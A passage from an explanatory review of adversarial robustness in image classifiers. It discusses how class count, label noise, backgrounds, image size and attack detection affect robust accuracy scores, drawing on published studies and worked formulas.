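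Wrong labels can remove the separation between classes even when images of different classes are far apart. Sanyal and colleagues found mislabelled training images in both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Suppose the images of a class form tight clusters of radius ρ, and a small share of training images have the wrong label. With enough training images, every cluster contains a mislabelled image. A network that fits all its training data must misclassify that image, and every other image in the cluster is within 2ρ of it. The network can still have high clean accuracy, because it may misclassify only those few images.

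The separation between a dataset's images also doesn't show how people would label the images an attacker could create. CIFAR-10's classes are more than three times as far apart as they need to be for a budget of 8/255, but Bartoldson and colleagues found attacked images within that budget that people read as another class. The ideal classifier in the proof would give those images their original labels, which most people would disagree with.

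### Comparing scores for different numbers of classes

A classifier that gives the same answer for every image is immune to attack. On a balanced dataset with K classes, its clean accuracy and robust accuracy are both 1/K, which is 50% for two classes and 1% for a hundred. Adversarial training can produce such a classifier, as it did with the smallest networks of Mądry and colleagues.

Raw scores for different K therefore need rescaling before anyone compares them. A simple formula sets the constant classifier to 0 and a perfect one to 1:

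rescaled score = (robust accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Robust accuracy can be rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1. If a model has a robust accuracy of 55% on two equally common classes, its rescaled score is (0.55 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.10, barely better than always predicting the same class. With ten such classes, the score is (0.55 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.50, and with a hundred, it is (0.55 − 0.01)/0.99 = 0.545. A rescaled score of 0.50 requires a robust accuracy of 75% with two classes, 55% with ten, and 50.5% with a hundred.

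| Number of classes | Score of a constant classifier | Rescaled score at 55% robust accuracy | Robust accuracy needed for a rescaled score of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.10 | 75% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.50 | 55% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.545 | 50.5% |

Rescaling accuracy to correct for what a constant answer would score makes a large difference with two or three classes and a small one above ten. On RobustBench, the best robust accuracies of 73.71% for CIFAR-10 and 59.68% for ImageNet become 0.708 and 0.596, so most of the gap remains. Rescaling does not correct for other differences in difficulty, such as similar classes or different perturbation budgets.

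Other models can score lower than the constant classifier. An undefended model usually has a robust accuracy of 0%, which gives a rescaled score of −1 with two classes and −0.11 with ten. If the classes vary in size, as they do in GTSRB, the best constant classifier always predicts the most common class, and that class's share of the images should replace 1/K in the formula.

Robust accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, so confusing a maple with an oak lowers it as much as confusing a maple with a bus. Untargeted attacks usually cause the first kind of mistake, because the nearest decision boundary tends to be with a similar class. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that the classes in each dataset studied fall into groups whose members are easily mistaken for one another. A model that rarely makes serious errors can therefore score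 low on a dataset with many near-duplicate classes.

Scoring by groups as well as by individual classes shows how much of the loss comes from confusions within a group. Whether these matter depends on the use. Mixing up two species of tree may be harmless in a photo search, but two speed-limit signs look nearly the same and require different driving. A targeted attack is more informative for the signs, because the tester can measure how often an attacker makes the model classify a 30 sign as an 80.

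Very small numbers of classes create a technical problem as well, because AutoAttack's targeted difference of logits ratio needs at least four. To see why, write the model's scores in descending order as z₁, z₂, z₃ and z₄, with z_y for the correct class and z_t for the attacker's target. The loss is

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2)

A simpler denominator, z₁ − z₃, would need only three classes. But if the correct class ranked first and the target third, the numerator and denominator would be equal, so the loss would stay at −1 and the attack would have no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein added the fourth score to prevent this.

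With three classes, a tester can use Croce and Hein's untargeted version of the loss, which has z₁ − z₃ in the denominator and the highest wrong score in place of z_t. With two classes, no loss of this type can work, because the only difference available is z₁ − z₂, and dividing it by itself removes all the information. The tester can use the plain difference between the two scores instead, though Croce and Hein warn that extremely large or small scores could still mask the gradient. In both cases, the result does not come from the standard AutoAttack, so a report that lists it beside RobustBench scores should note which attacks were run.

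## Backgrounds and the kind of scene

The background of an image can affect how easy the image is to attack. Two photographs of the same cat in the same light can differ in this way if one has a plain wall behind the cat and the other a cluttered garden. An attacker may change background pixels even though they don't define the object. A network can also learn to rely on the background when it correlates with the label, as water does with ships.

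These two effects work together, as the four-pixel classifier with weights (2, −1, 1, −2) shows. Suppose its first and last pixels are background. With ε = 0.1, an attacker who may change only the two object pixels lowers the score by 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.2, from 0.3 to 0.1, and the classifier still answers A. An attacker who may also change the background lowers the score by 0.6 in total, which flips the answer. If both background weights were zero, changing those pixels would have no effect, so extra pixels help the attacker only to the extent that the network uses them.

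### Robust accuracy class by class

In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues measured robust accuracy separately for each class in six datasets. They trained a network adversarially on each dataset and attacked it with PGD, at ε = 0.3 for MNIST, 0.007 for ImageNet and 0.031 (about 8/255) for the rest. STL-10 has ten classes of animals and vehicles, much like CIFAR-10. The table gives the gap in robust accuracy between the best and worst class, in percentage points.

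| Dataset | Gap in clean accuracy, ordinary training | Gap in robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| SVHN | 5.5 | 37.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.8 | 52.8 |
| STL-10 | 36.1 | 51.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.0 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet | 68.0 | 78.0 |

The paper's graphs for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet show only 12 randomly chosen classes. If the table uses the same sample, the gaps across all classes are probably larger.

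On CIFAR-10, one adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 71.6% for automobiles and 25.3% for cats. Automobiles had the highest accuracy and cats the lowest in all 20 combinations of four training methods and five attacks, so the images must account for much of the difference. The same network averaged 66.3% on the four vehicle classes and 42.8% on the six animal classes, so a dataset with a larger share of vehicles would have given a higher score.

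Stronger attacks widen the accuracy gap between easy and hard classes. Replacing FGSM with PGD lowered this network's accuracy by 16 points on cats and 10 on automobiles. Tian and colleagues designed an attack that multiplies the network's raw scores by a constant before computing the loss, which helps when the network spreads its confidence evenly over the classes. Against one defence, it cut robust accuracy from 60.7% to 50.4% overall, and from 47.9% to 23.0% on deer. A weak attack will therefore overestimate robustness more on a dataset full of hard classes than on one full of easy classes.

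Networks are less robust on cats partly because cats look like dogs. Of 200 attacked cat images that a network took for dogs, 119 became robust when the team removed dogs from the training set and retrained. When the team instead gave robustness on dogs less weight in training, robust accuracy rose from 26.2% to 33.6% on cats and fell from 43.0% to 34.1% on dogs.

### Coloured digits and white walls

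Tian and colleagues suspected that MNIST's uniform background was another reason for its high scores. They turned the digits into colour images and gave each digit one of two sets of background colours, the same in training and testing. The digits 2 and 3 shared one set, for example, and 5 had the other. The colours had almost no effect on the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks. Under attack, an adversarially trained network mistook digits only for others with the same background.

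This experiment used a budget of ε = 0.5 to make the pattern visible. That budget can turn a black-and-white digit plain grey, so the result shows which mistakes a background encourages, but not how much it reduces robust accuracy at the customary 0.3. The colours also partly revealed the label, unlike MNIST's black background.

The team then ranked CIFAR-10's cat pictures by how confidently a network still recognized them under attack, and noticed that the most robust ones had pure white backgrounds. They took one picture on which the attack could fool the network, cut out the cat by hand and put it on white. This made the picture robust and hardly changed the network's prediction without an attack.

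That example is a single image, but the same paper repeats the test on all 1,000 cats in the test set. This is much better evidence, though it still covers only one class of one dataset. The table shows how many cat pictures received each of three labels.

| Cat pictures | Labelled cat | Labelled dog | Labelled airplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original background, no attack | 710 | 88 | 18 |
| White background, no attack | 742 | 59 | 39 |
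| Original background, attacked | 262 | 254 | 34 |
| White background, attacked | 403 | 136 | 76 |

Robust accuracy on cats rose from 26.2% to 40.3%, while clean accuracy rose only from 71.0% to 74.2%. Among the cats that the network recognized without an attack, the share it still recognized under attack rose from 37% to 54%. The paper mentions no restriction on which pixels the attack could change, so the gain probably doesn't come from the attacker having fewer pixels to change.

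But the team put only cats on white. If white backgrounds are more common among CIFAR-10's cats than its dogs, white may just make the network more likely to answer "cat". Cats would then look more robust and dogs less so, with no overall gain. The rise in airplane labels suggests that white carries some information about the class, perhaps because many airplanes appear against a pale sky. Putting all ten classes on white would settle whether it improves robustness overall.

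### Cutting the background out

Vaishnavi, Cong and colleagues (2019), in *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, removed backgrounds from whole datasets. They suggested that rounding pixel values protects MNIST because it restores the black background, and that other images might benefit if their backgrounds were black too. To test this, they needed object masks, which mark the object's pixels.

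They made masks for GTSRB with an algorithm that relies on the signs' central position and strong colours. For everyday objects they used MS-COCO, a photograph collection with masks included, and cut out objects from ten classes at 32 × 32 pixels. They trained the same type of network on full and masked images, and attacked each network with ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255. All figures are percentages.

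| Dataset and training | Clean, full image | Clean, object only | Robust, full image | Robust, object only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO, undefended | 79.46 | 81.64 | 2.28 | 3.01 |
| MS-COCO, adversarial training | 61.51 | 72.92 | 30.80 | 53.62 |
| GTSRB, undefended | 98.04 | 98.04 | 18.69 | 38.38 |
| GTSRB, adversarial training | 89.54 | 91.20 | 55.25 | 64.57 |

With adversarial training, removing the background raised robust accuracy by 22.8 points on MS-COCO and 9.3 on GTSRB. (The paper's conclusion gives 1.7 points for GTSRB, which is the gain in clean accuracy.)

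The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because in the masked images the attacker could change only the object's pixels, which made up about 56% of each MS-COCO image and 25% of each GTSRB image. A mask also shows the object's outline in black pixels that the attacker can't change, and an outline alone can distinguish a bottle from a cow. Vaishnavi and colleagues call their results an upper bound, since a real system would have to find the object on its own, and an attacker could interfere with that step.

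*Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021) came closer to separating the effects. Borji trained three undefended networks on MS-COCO objects, using the full image, the image cropped to a box around the object, or the object alone on a dark background. Their clean accuracies were 66.9%, 78% and 80.3%. The network trained on cut-out objects resisted FGSM and five-step PGD best, even though the attacker could also change the dark background. Robustness rose again when Borji erased the attacker's changes to the background. This suggests that a plain background helps by itself and that preventing the attacker from changing it helps further.

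However, the test used only 300 images and weak attacks, and the network with the highest robustness also had the highest clean accuracy. A larger test in the same paper used 1,130 photographs from ObjectNet, a collection of household objects that people photographed in their own homes. Cropping each photograph to a box around the object raised one network's accuracy under FGSM at 2/255 from 2.39% to 10.62%. Cropping also enlarged the object and raised clean accuracy by 20 to 30 points, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to removing the background.

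### Backgrounds that give away the label

Networks use backgrounds to classify images. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, to make a dataset called ImageNet-9. Networks they trained on backgrounds alone were right about 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

To measure this reliance when the object is present, Xiao and colleagues cut out each object and pasted it onto other backgrounds. In Mixed-Same, the new background comes from another picture of the same class. In Mixed-Rand, it comes from a picture of a random class. The background gap is

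background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

One network trained on ImageNet scored 82.3% on one set and 76.3% on the other, a gap of 6.0 points. Both sets contain pasted objects with rough edges, so the edges can't explain the gap. They could explain a gap between either set and the original photographs. Gaps ranged from 6 to 14 points for networks trained on ImageNet and from 13 to 22 for those trained only on the nine classes.

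Xiao and colleagues also looked for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, they found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class. A single insect background made a network classify 52% of the pictures of other things as insects.

These numbers measure something different from robust accuracy. A background swap can change most of an image's pixels by any amount, but it leaves the object alone, and in Mixed-Rand the background is not chosen to fool the network. Even the 87.5% comes from a search through whole photographs with no perturbation budget, so it does not measure resistance to changes of 8/255. Newer work often calls background swaps a robustness test too. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026), for instance, a network mistook a jay on a beach for a sea lion.

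Adversarial training can make a network less robust to background changes. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, measured the background gap of 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks. Nine of the ten trained against ℓ2 attacks had a larger gap than undefended networks, as did five of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks. In the worst ℓ2 case they quote, random backgrounds reduced the network's accuracy by 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the undefended version.

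Their explanation starts from a linear model with weights θ. For an attack with budget ε in the ℓp norm, they show that the average squared error under attack is

(1 − 2/π)·σ² + (√(2/π)·σ + ε·‖θ‖_q)², where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here σ is the typical size of the model's error without an attack. The last term penalizes large weights, and the attacker's norm determines how to measure their size. Suppose an object feature and a background feature always have the same value. The model can put a weight of 1 on the object, or 0.5 on each, and predict equally well. Against ℓ2 attacks (q = 2), the size of the weights is 1 in the first case and √(0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 0.71 in the second, so training favours using the background. Against ℓ∞ attacks (q = 1), the size is 1 in both cases, so using the background has no advantage.

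That changes if the background feature is larger. If it is always three times the object feature, a weight of 1/3 on the background alone predicts just as well, and the ℓ∞ penalty falls by two thirds. A small change to an image can blur the markings on a bird but can't turn blue water into green grass, so relying on the water may help a network withstand attack.

A background that helps predict the class can therefore raise measured robustness. Moayeri and colleagues tested a similar cue by tinting most CIFAR-10 images from five classes slightly red and most images from the other five slightly green. They varied how reliably the tint matched the class and kept the same pattern in the test images. As the tint became more reliable, accuracy under attack rose by up to four times as much as clean accuracy. The tint was artificial and covered the whole image, unlike a natural background, but the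 result contradicts the view that irrelevant features always make networks fragile.

Whether a background raises or lowers robust accuracy depends on how easily the attacker can disguise it. Busy textures that the network partly relies on help the attacker. A large, uniform area of colour that matches the label, such as the sea behind a ship, helps the network, although a network that relies on the sea will fail when a ship appears on dry land. High robust accuracy on a dataset with such uniform backgrounds may show only that the backgrounds are hard to disguise.

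### Digits and objects in the same picture

Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, asked whether robustness depends on the images or on what the network must recognize in them. They compared digits with objects and left scenes and textures to later work. For each of three types of network, they trained 20 copies on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10, with the same training settings. They enlarged the digits to CIFAR-10's format so that each MNIST network could start from the same random weights as a CIFAR-10 network.

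None of the networks had adversarial training. The attack was FGSM at nine strengths, from 0 to 0.3. If f(ε) is accuracy at strength ε, their measure of robustness is the average accuracy over this range divided by clean accuracy:

R = [ area under f(ε) from 0 to 0.3 ] / [ 0.3 · f(0) ]

A network whose accuracy never drops has R = 1. If accuracy falls in a straight line from 80% at ε = 0 to zero at ε = 0.3, the area is 0.12 and R = 0.12/(0.3 × 0.8) = 0.5.

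As a control, the team blended each digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph in equal parts. They trained some networks to classify the digit and others to classify the object, so both groups saw the same kind of image. The table gives the average R for two of the three network types after full training.

| Pictures and task | ResNet-50 | Fully connected network |
|---|---|---|
| Digits alone | 0.57 | 0.31 |
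| Digits in blended pictures | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Objects alone | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Objects in blended pictures | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Networks that named the digit in the blended pictures were much more robust than networks that named the object in the same pictures, so robustness depends on the task. Kunhardt and colleagues conclude that it also depends on the pictures, because digits became easier to attack when a photograph was overlaid on them.

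Both clutter and lower contrast could explain that drop. Blending in equal parts halves the digit's contrast, which is equivalent to doubling the attacker's budget. A fair control would blend each digit with plain grey, which lowers the contrast without adding clutter. Contrast may also contribute to the difference between the tasks, since even after blending, a white digit on black stands out more than most objects do.

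The figures for objects are also close to chance. A network with 80% clean accuracy that guessed at random at every nonzero strength would have an R of about 0.125, so 0.14 is hardly better. The comparison of digits with objects is convincing as a ranking of undefended networks under FGSM. But about nine tenths of the range from 0 to 0.3 lies above 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, so R is weak evidence of how defended networks would compare at normal budgets.

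### Attacks on the background alone

Recent attacks confirm that an attacker can do harm without touching the object:

- *Attack Anything* (2024) uses object masks to confine its changes to the background, and aims to stop object detectors, which find and label the things in a picture, from detecting anything at all.
- *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) introduces PatchMap, a benchmark that tries adversarial patches all over an image, on the object and off it. It finds stable "hot-spots" where patches do the most damage.
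- *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) keeps the main object and paints evidence for the wrong class into the scene around it. One example leaves a teapot in the foreground and adds a castle behind it, so that the network answers "castle".

A patch or a painted castle isn't limited to small changes in pixel values, so these results aren't comparable with robust accuracy on RobustBench. In the castle picture, it is even debatable whether the answer is wrong.

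Other recent studies replace backgrounds without using adversarial attacks. *ContextShift* (2026) found that plain colours harmed object detectors least and low-frequency noise, which looks like soft blotches, harmed them most. In *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), recognition worsened steadily as the new background became less related to the object. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) examines classifiers that pick the label whose description best helps an image generator reconstruct the picture. These classifiers add up the reconstruction error over every pixel, so a large background can outweigh the object.

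*Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (2025) reports that teaching a network to ignore the background lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared small per-pixel attacks on the object alone with equally small attacks on the background alone for classifiers with modern adversarial training.

### What a dataset needs for such a test

The necessary images depend on the question:

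| Question | What the dataset needs |
|---|---|
| Does the network rely on the background? | Object masks, and spare backgrounds from the same class and from others |
| How much do background pixels help the attacker? | Masks accurate enough to confine an attack to one region |
| Do plain backgrounds make images harder to attack? | Objects of every class on the same set of backgrounds |

CIFAR-10 and GTSRB come without masks. MS-COCO has them, and so does ImageNet-S, a masked subset of ImageNet. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, introduced RIVAL10, which has masks for about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes that match CIFAR-10's. They added random noise to either the object or the background and computed

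relative foreground sensitivity = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

where a_bg is accuracy with a noisy background, a_fg is accuracy with a noisy object, and ā is the average of the two. If accuracy is 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object, the result is 0.2/(2 × 0.3) = 0.33. Positive values mean that the network depends more on the object. A tester could use the same formula with robust accuracies, by running PGD on each region in place of the noise.

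The size of each region affects the comparison. Under an ℓ∞ budget, an attacker can make a larger total change to a background that fills three quarters of the picture than to an object that fills one quarter. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues therefore repeated their test with noise of equal ℓ2 length in both regions and got similar results. An attack could also control for size by changing the same number of pixels in each region.

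Poor masks make any of these tests unreliable. The GTSRB masks that Vaishnavi and colleagues made kept only a quarter of each image, which they blame partly on mistakes by their algorithm. Xiao and colleagues checked their test images by hand and removed those whose masks missed the object or included much of the background. Even a good mask can reveal the class through its shape or size. A network trained only on cut-out objects correctly classified about 23% of images with the object removed, about twice the rate of guessing, apparently because the size of the gap was a clue.

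A test with controlled backgrounds needs more than one colour, because the network may associate a single colour with a class. *How Far Is Too Far?* uses plain black, plain white and random noise that has the coarse structure of a photograph. An adversarial version of that test would put every class on each background, train or choose one robust network, and attack all the pictures with the same budget.

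## Image size and the size of the allowed change

Giving every picture the same budget is a fair test only if the pictures are the same size. Suppose an image has d pixel values and an attacker may change each by at most ε. The change has its greatest ℓ2 length when every value moves by the full ε:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²) ≤ √(d · ε²) = ε√d

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a budget of 8/255 per value allows an ℓ2 change of up to 8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 1.7. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows up to 4/255 × √150,528 ≈ 6.1. The attacker can change each value of the ImageNet image by only half as much, but the ℓ2 change can be 3.5 times as large.

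A fixed ℓ2 budget has the opposite problem. The last column of the table shows, in steps of 1/255, how far an attacker can move every value at once with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

| Images | Values (d) | Usual ℓ∞ budget | Largest ℓ2 change it allows | Change per value with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 4.6 steps |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.7 | 2.3 steps |
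| ImageNet at 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.1 | 0.3 steps |

On the ImageNet picture, rounding would erase a change of 0.3 steps to every value when the attacker saved the file, so the attacker would have to concentrate the change in fewer pixels. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, suggest scaling the budget for an ℓp norm as ε_p = ε∞ · d^(1/p), where ε∞ is a fixed change per value. This keeps the change in proportion to the image. By this rule, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to 3.5 at 224 × 224.

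### Why a larger image might be easier to attack

Scaling the budget makes tests at different sizes comparable, but larger images might still be more vulnerable at the same change per value. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that an attack's effect on a linear model grows in proportion to the number of pixels. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that this assumes the weights stay the same size as pixels are added, whereas real networks use smaller weights when they have more inputs.

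Consider a single unit connected to all d pixel values. Designers usually choose random starting weights of typical size 1/√d, so that the unit's output stays about equally strong however many inputs it has. An ℓ∞ attacker moves each input by ε in the harmful direction, and the effects add up:

d inputs × ε × 1/√d = ε√d

The ordinary signal stays the same size while the attack's effect grows with √d, which is proportional to the side of the image. The same ε is therefore seven times as effective at 224 pixels a side as at 32. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that this scaling holds for a wide class of networks before training, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The proof doesn't cover networks with residual connections, which most modern image networks have, and it doesn't establish whether the scaling holds after training.

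In a test on trained networks, CIFAR-10 images were enlarged to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and similar networks with equal numbers of parameters were trained at each size. Clean accuracy was the same at every size, but vulnerability rose with the square root of the number of pixels. Adversarial training weakened this trend and, when strong enough, removed it, but by then clean accuracy had begun to fall. The attack changed each value by only 0.08% of its range, about a fortieth of the usual 8/255. The results are therefore good evidence about the slope of the loss around an image, but weaker evidence about attacks of the usual size.

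The same linear reasoning predicts how often attacks succeed when an attacker can change only some of the pixel values. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, ran PGD on random subsets of the pixel values in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures. Success depended on ε multiplied by the fraction of values attacked under an ℓ∞ budget, and on ε multiplied by the square root of that fraction under an ℓ2 budget. An attacker who can change a random quarter of the values by up to 8/255 therefore succeeds about as often as one who can change them all by up to 2/255. This gives a rough way to compare attacks confined to part of a picture, although the pixels of an object are not a random selection.

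### The reply from enlarged digits

In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) tested whether image size matters in principle by replacing each MNIST pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They proved that an ℓ2 change of size ε is enough to fool every possible classifier on a given share of the original digits if and only if a change of size bε is enough on the same share of the enlarged digits.

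A classifier for enlarged digits can average each block and pass the result to a classifier for the originals. Averaging reduces the ℓ2 length of any change by a factor of at least b, so a change of length bε on the large image becomes one of at most ε on the small image. Enlarging an altered small digit multiplies the length of the change by exactly b. For ℓ∞ attacks, neither averaging nor enlarging increases the largest change to any pixel value, so the same ε sets the same limit at every image size.

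Ordinary training doesn't find this averaging classifier. Without adversarial training, the networks for enlarged digits were far easier to fool. With it, the ℓ2 change that a network withstood roughly doubled each time the digits' width doubled, from the original size to 56 × 56 and then to 112 × 112, as the theorem predicts. Shafahi and colleagues therefore attribute the extra fragility to the training.

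They also compared enlarged MNIST, which has 3,136 values per image, with CIFAR-10, which has 3,072. Both have ten classes. CIFAR-10 was much easier to attack, with or without adversarial training, and the number of values can't explain the difference. They attributed it to CIFAR-10's more complex images. Enlarged digits are still nearly black and white, so pixel values probably explain part of the gap too.

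Some theorems do say that large images are doomed, but they assume that images spread widely over the space of possible pixel values, as in the uniformly random images of Ding and colleagues. One such result, also by Shafahi and colleagues, applies to any class to which the classifier assigns at most half the space. In corrected form, it says that the share of the class's images that the classifier either gets wrong or an attacker can flip with an ℓ2 change of ε is at least

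1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

U measures how tightly the class is packed at its densest point. If a class were spread evenly over a tenth of all possible images, U would be 10, and a change of length 1 would be enough for at least 93% of the class at any image size. Real photographs are packed far more tightly. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) estimates the volume that classes of real images occupy and finds that it shrinks at least exponentially as the number of values grows. With these estimates, the formula gives a negative share, so it sets no useful minimum.

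### The same photographs at several sizes

Enlarging the digits by copying pixels adds no detail, so it doesn't show what happens with pictures that really are sharper. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues took about 80,000 ImageNet pictures in 12 merged classes, at 256 × 256 pixels, and made smaller copies. Adversarially trained networks had a much better combination of accuracy and robustness on the full-size pictures than on the shrunken ones.

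Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran a larger test with photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, photographs of 30 kinds of food, and pictures made by ten image generators. They shrank the images in each collection to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side and trained 16 models per size, covering four types of network with and without defences. They measured the mean squared change needed to fool a model on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. From 64 to 400 pixels, the mean squared change needed to fool the most robust model at each size fell about sixfold on food and more than twentyfold on generated pictures.

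The choice of measure matters because the ℓ2 length of a change is √(d × mean squared change). The converted figures for the best food model, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, are below.

| Side in pixels | Typical change per value, in steps of 1/255 | ℓ2 length of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 128 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 256 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| 400 | 1.9 | 5.2 |

Models are easier to fool on larger images if we measure the change per value, and harder if we measure the total change. The middle column would stay constant for a defence as good as the averaging classifier, and the last column would stay constant if the √d argument applied in full. This model falls between the two. An undefended MobileNet, a small network for phones, comes close to the √d prediction, since the ℓ2 change it could withstand rose only from 0.39 to 0.46 as the images grew.

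Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not establish the cause. One possible cause is that they used the same number of training images at every size, whereas larger images need more training data in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also used an unusual form of adversarial training, in which images were altered just enough to fool the network instead of by the worst change within a fixed limit.

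The result also doesn't necessarily conflict with the one from shrunken ImageNet pictures. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues counted only images that a model had classified correctly, so the higher clean accuracy on larger pictures didn't count in their favor. When the team counted all images, models for larger pictures could do better at very small budgets and worse at larger ones.

Pan and Zufelt tested smaller sizes, again without adversarial training. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they compared images of 14, 28 and 56 pixels a side, and networks were most robust on the smallest, with one exception. On CIFAR-100, the original 32 × 32 images did better than versions at 16 or 64. They call this a "sweet spot", because shrinking destroys detail the network needs to separate 100 similar classes, and enlarging gives the attacker more pixels.

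Their other results are less useful. They couldn't get more than 65% clean accuracy by training a network from scratch on resized CIFAR-10 images, so they adapted one trained at 32 × 32, and the adaptation may have made it fragile. On ImageNet, every undefended network scored between 0% and 3.1% under attack. When they compressed or smoothed the images as a defence, larger images usually did better when the allowed change was small, but lost accuracy faster when it was large. However, the attacks don't appear to have taken the compression into account, and Shafahi and colleagues list compression among the defences that later attacks broke.

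### Resizing before or after the attack

Testers often have to resize images to fit a network, and the test changes depending on whether the attack comes before or after resizing. If a tester enlarges a 32 × 32 image to 224 × 224 and then attacks it, the attacker controls 49 times as many values and can add patterns finer than anything in the original. The attacker can't make those patterns if the attack comes before the image is enlarged.

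Shrinking an image can remove part of an attack. If a system averages each 7 × 7 block of a large picture, fine patterns cancel out, but a change that shifts a whole block the same way keeps its full size. An attacker who knows about the shrinking will use changes that shift whole blocks. The tester should therefore treat the resizing as the first layer of the model, attack the image at the size a real attacker would have, and report that image size along with the limit on the change.

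### Detecting attacks at three image sizes

Another argument against small images is based on how easily attacks can be detected. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that AutoAttack at 8/255 changes images so much that a simple detector catches nearly all of them. They also claim that results on CIFAR-10 do not carry over to larger images, because this kind of attack becomes easier to detect as images grow.

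They trained WideResNets without any defence on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and CelebA-HQ, whose celebrity portraits they sorted into four classes by hair colour. They used ImageNet and CelebA-HQ at 32, 64 and 128 pixels a side. They ran AutoAttack and five other attacks, including FGSM and PGD, against each network.

The detector uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to very fine. Attacks that look like random specks in the picture leave a regular trace in the strengths of these waves. Lorenz and colleagues gave the strengths to a standard classifier, such as a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), and trained it to tell attacked images from unaltered ones. One version of the detector examines only the input image, and another examines the network's internal features. Their measure is

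success after detection = share of images the attack fools × share of attacked images the detector misses

If an attack fools the network on 28% of images and the detector misses 55% of the attacked ones, the attack still succeeds on 15% of images after detection. The table gives percentages for AutoAttack and the input-only detector with a random forest.

| Images and budget | 32 pixels | 64 pixels | 128 pixels |
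|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 8/255, after detection | 11.0 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| CelebA-HQ, 8/255, after detection | 21.7 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, 1/255, after detection | 48.8 | 54.6 | 47.3 |
| CelebA-HQ, 1/255, before detection | 27.7 | 69.9 | 98.0 |
| CelebA-HQ, 1/255, after detection | 15.4 | 34.3 | 53.3 |

(The paper gives conflicting figures for CelebA-HQ at 8/255. These come from its main comparison of attacks.)

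The effect of image size on detection depends on the size of the allowed change. At 8/255, detection improves as images get larger. At 1/255, the detector misses about half of the attacked images, which is no better than chance, and the trend disappears on ImageNet and reverses on CelebA-HQ, where larger portraits are much easier to attack successfully.

The measure also doesn't count false alarms, so a detector that rejected every image would get a perfect score. Judging from the paper's figures for ImageNet at 8/255, the input-only detector rejected about a third of unaltered images at each size. The version with access to internal features was far more accurate in that setting and let through less than 1% of attacked images at all three sizes.

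A more basic problem is that the networks had no defence. AutoAttack fooled the network on 93% of ImageNet pictures at 32 × 32 with an allowed change of only 0.5/255, so the 8/255 changes that the detector found were far larger than an attacker would need. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which look for the smallest change that works, still fooled the network and escaped detection on roughly half of the images. An attacker may need 8/255 against an adversarially trained network, but Lorenz and colleagues didn't test one.

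The attacks also weren't designed to evade the detector, unlike those that Carlini and Wagner had designed to defeat earlier detectors. Even a detector that withstood such attacks would protect the classifier without making it more robust. Easy detection therefore doesn't show that the classifier is robust, and robust accuracy measures only the classifier.

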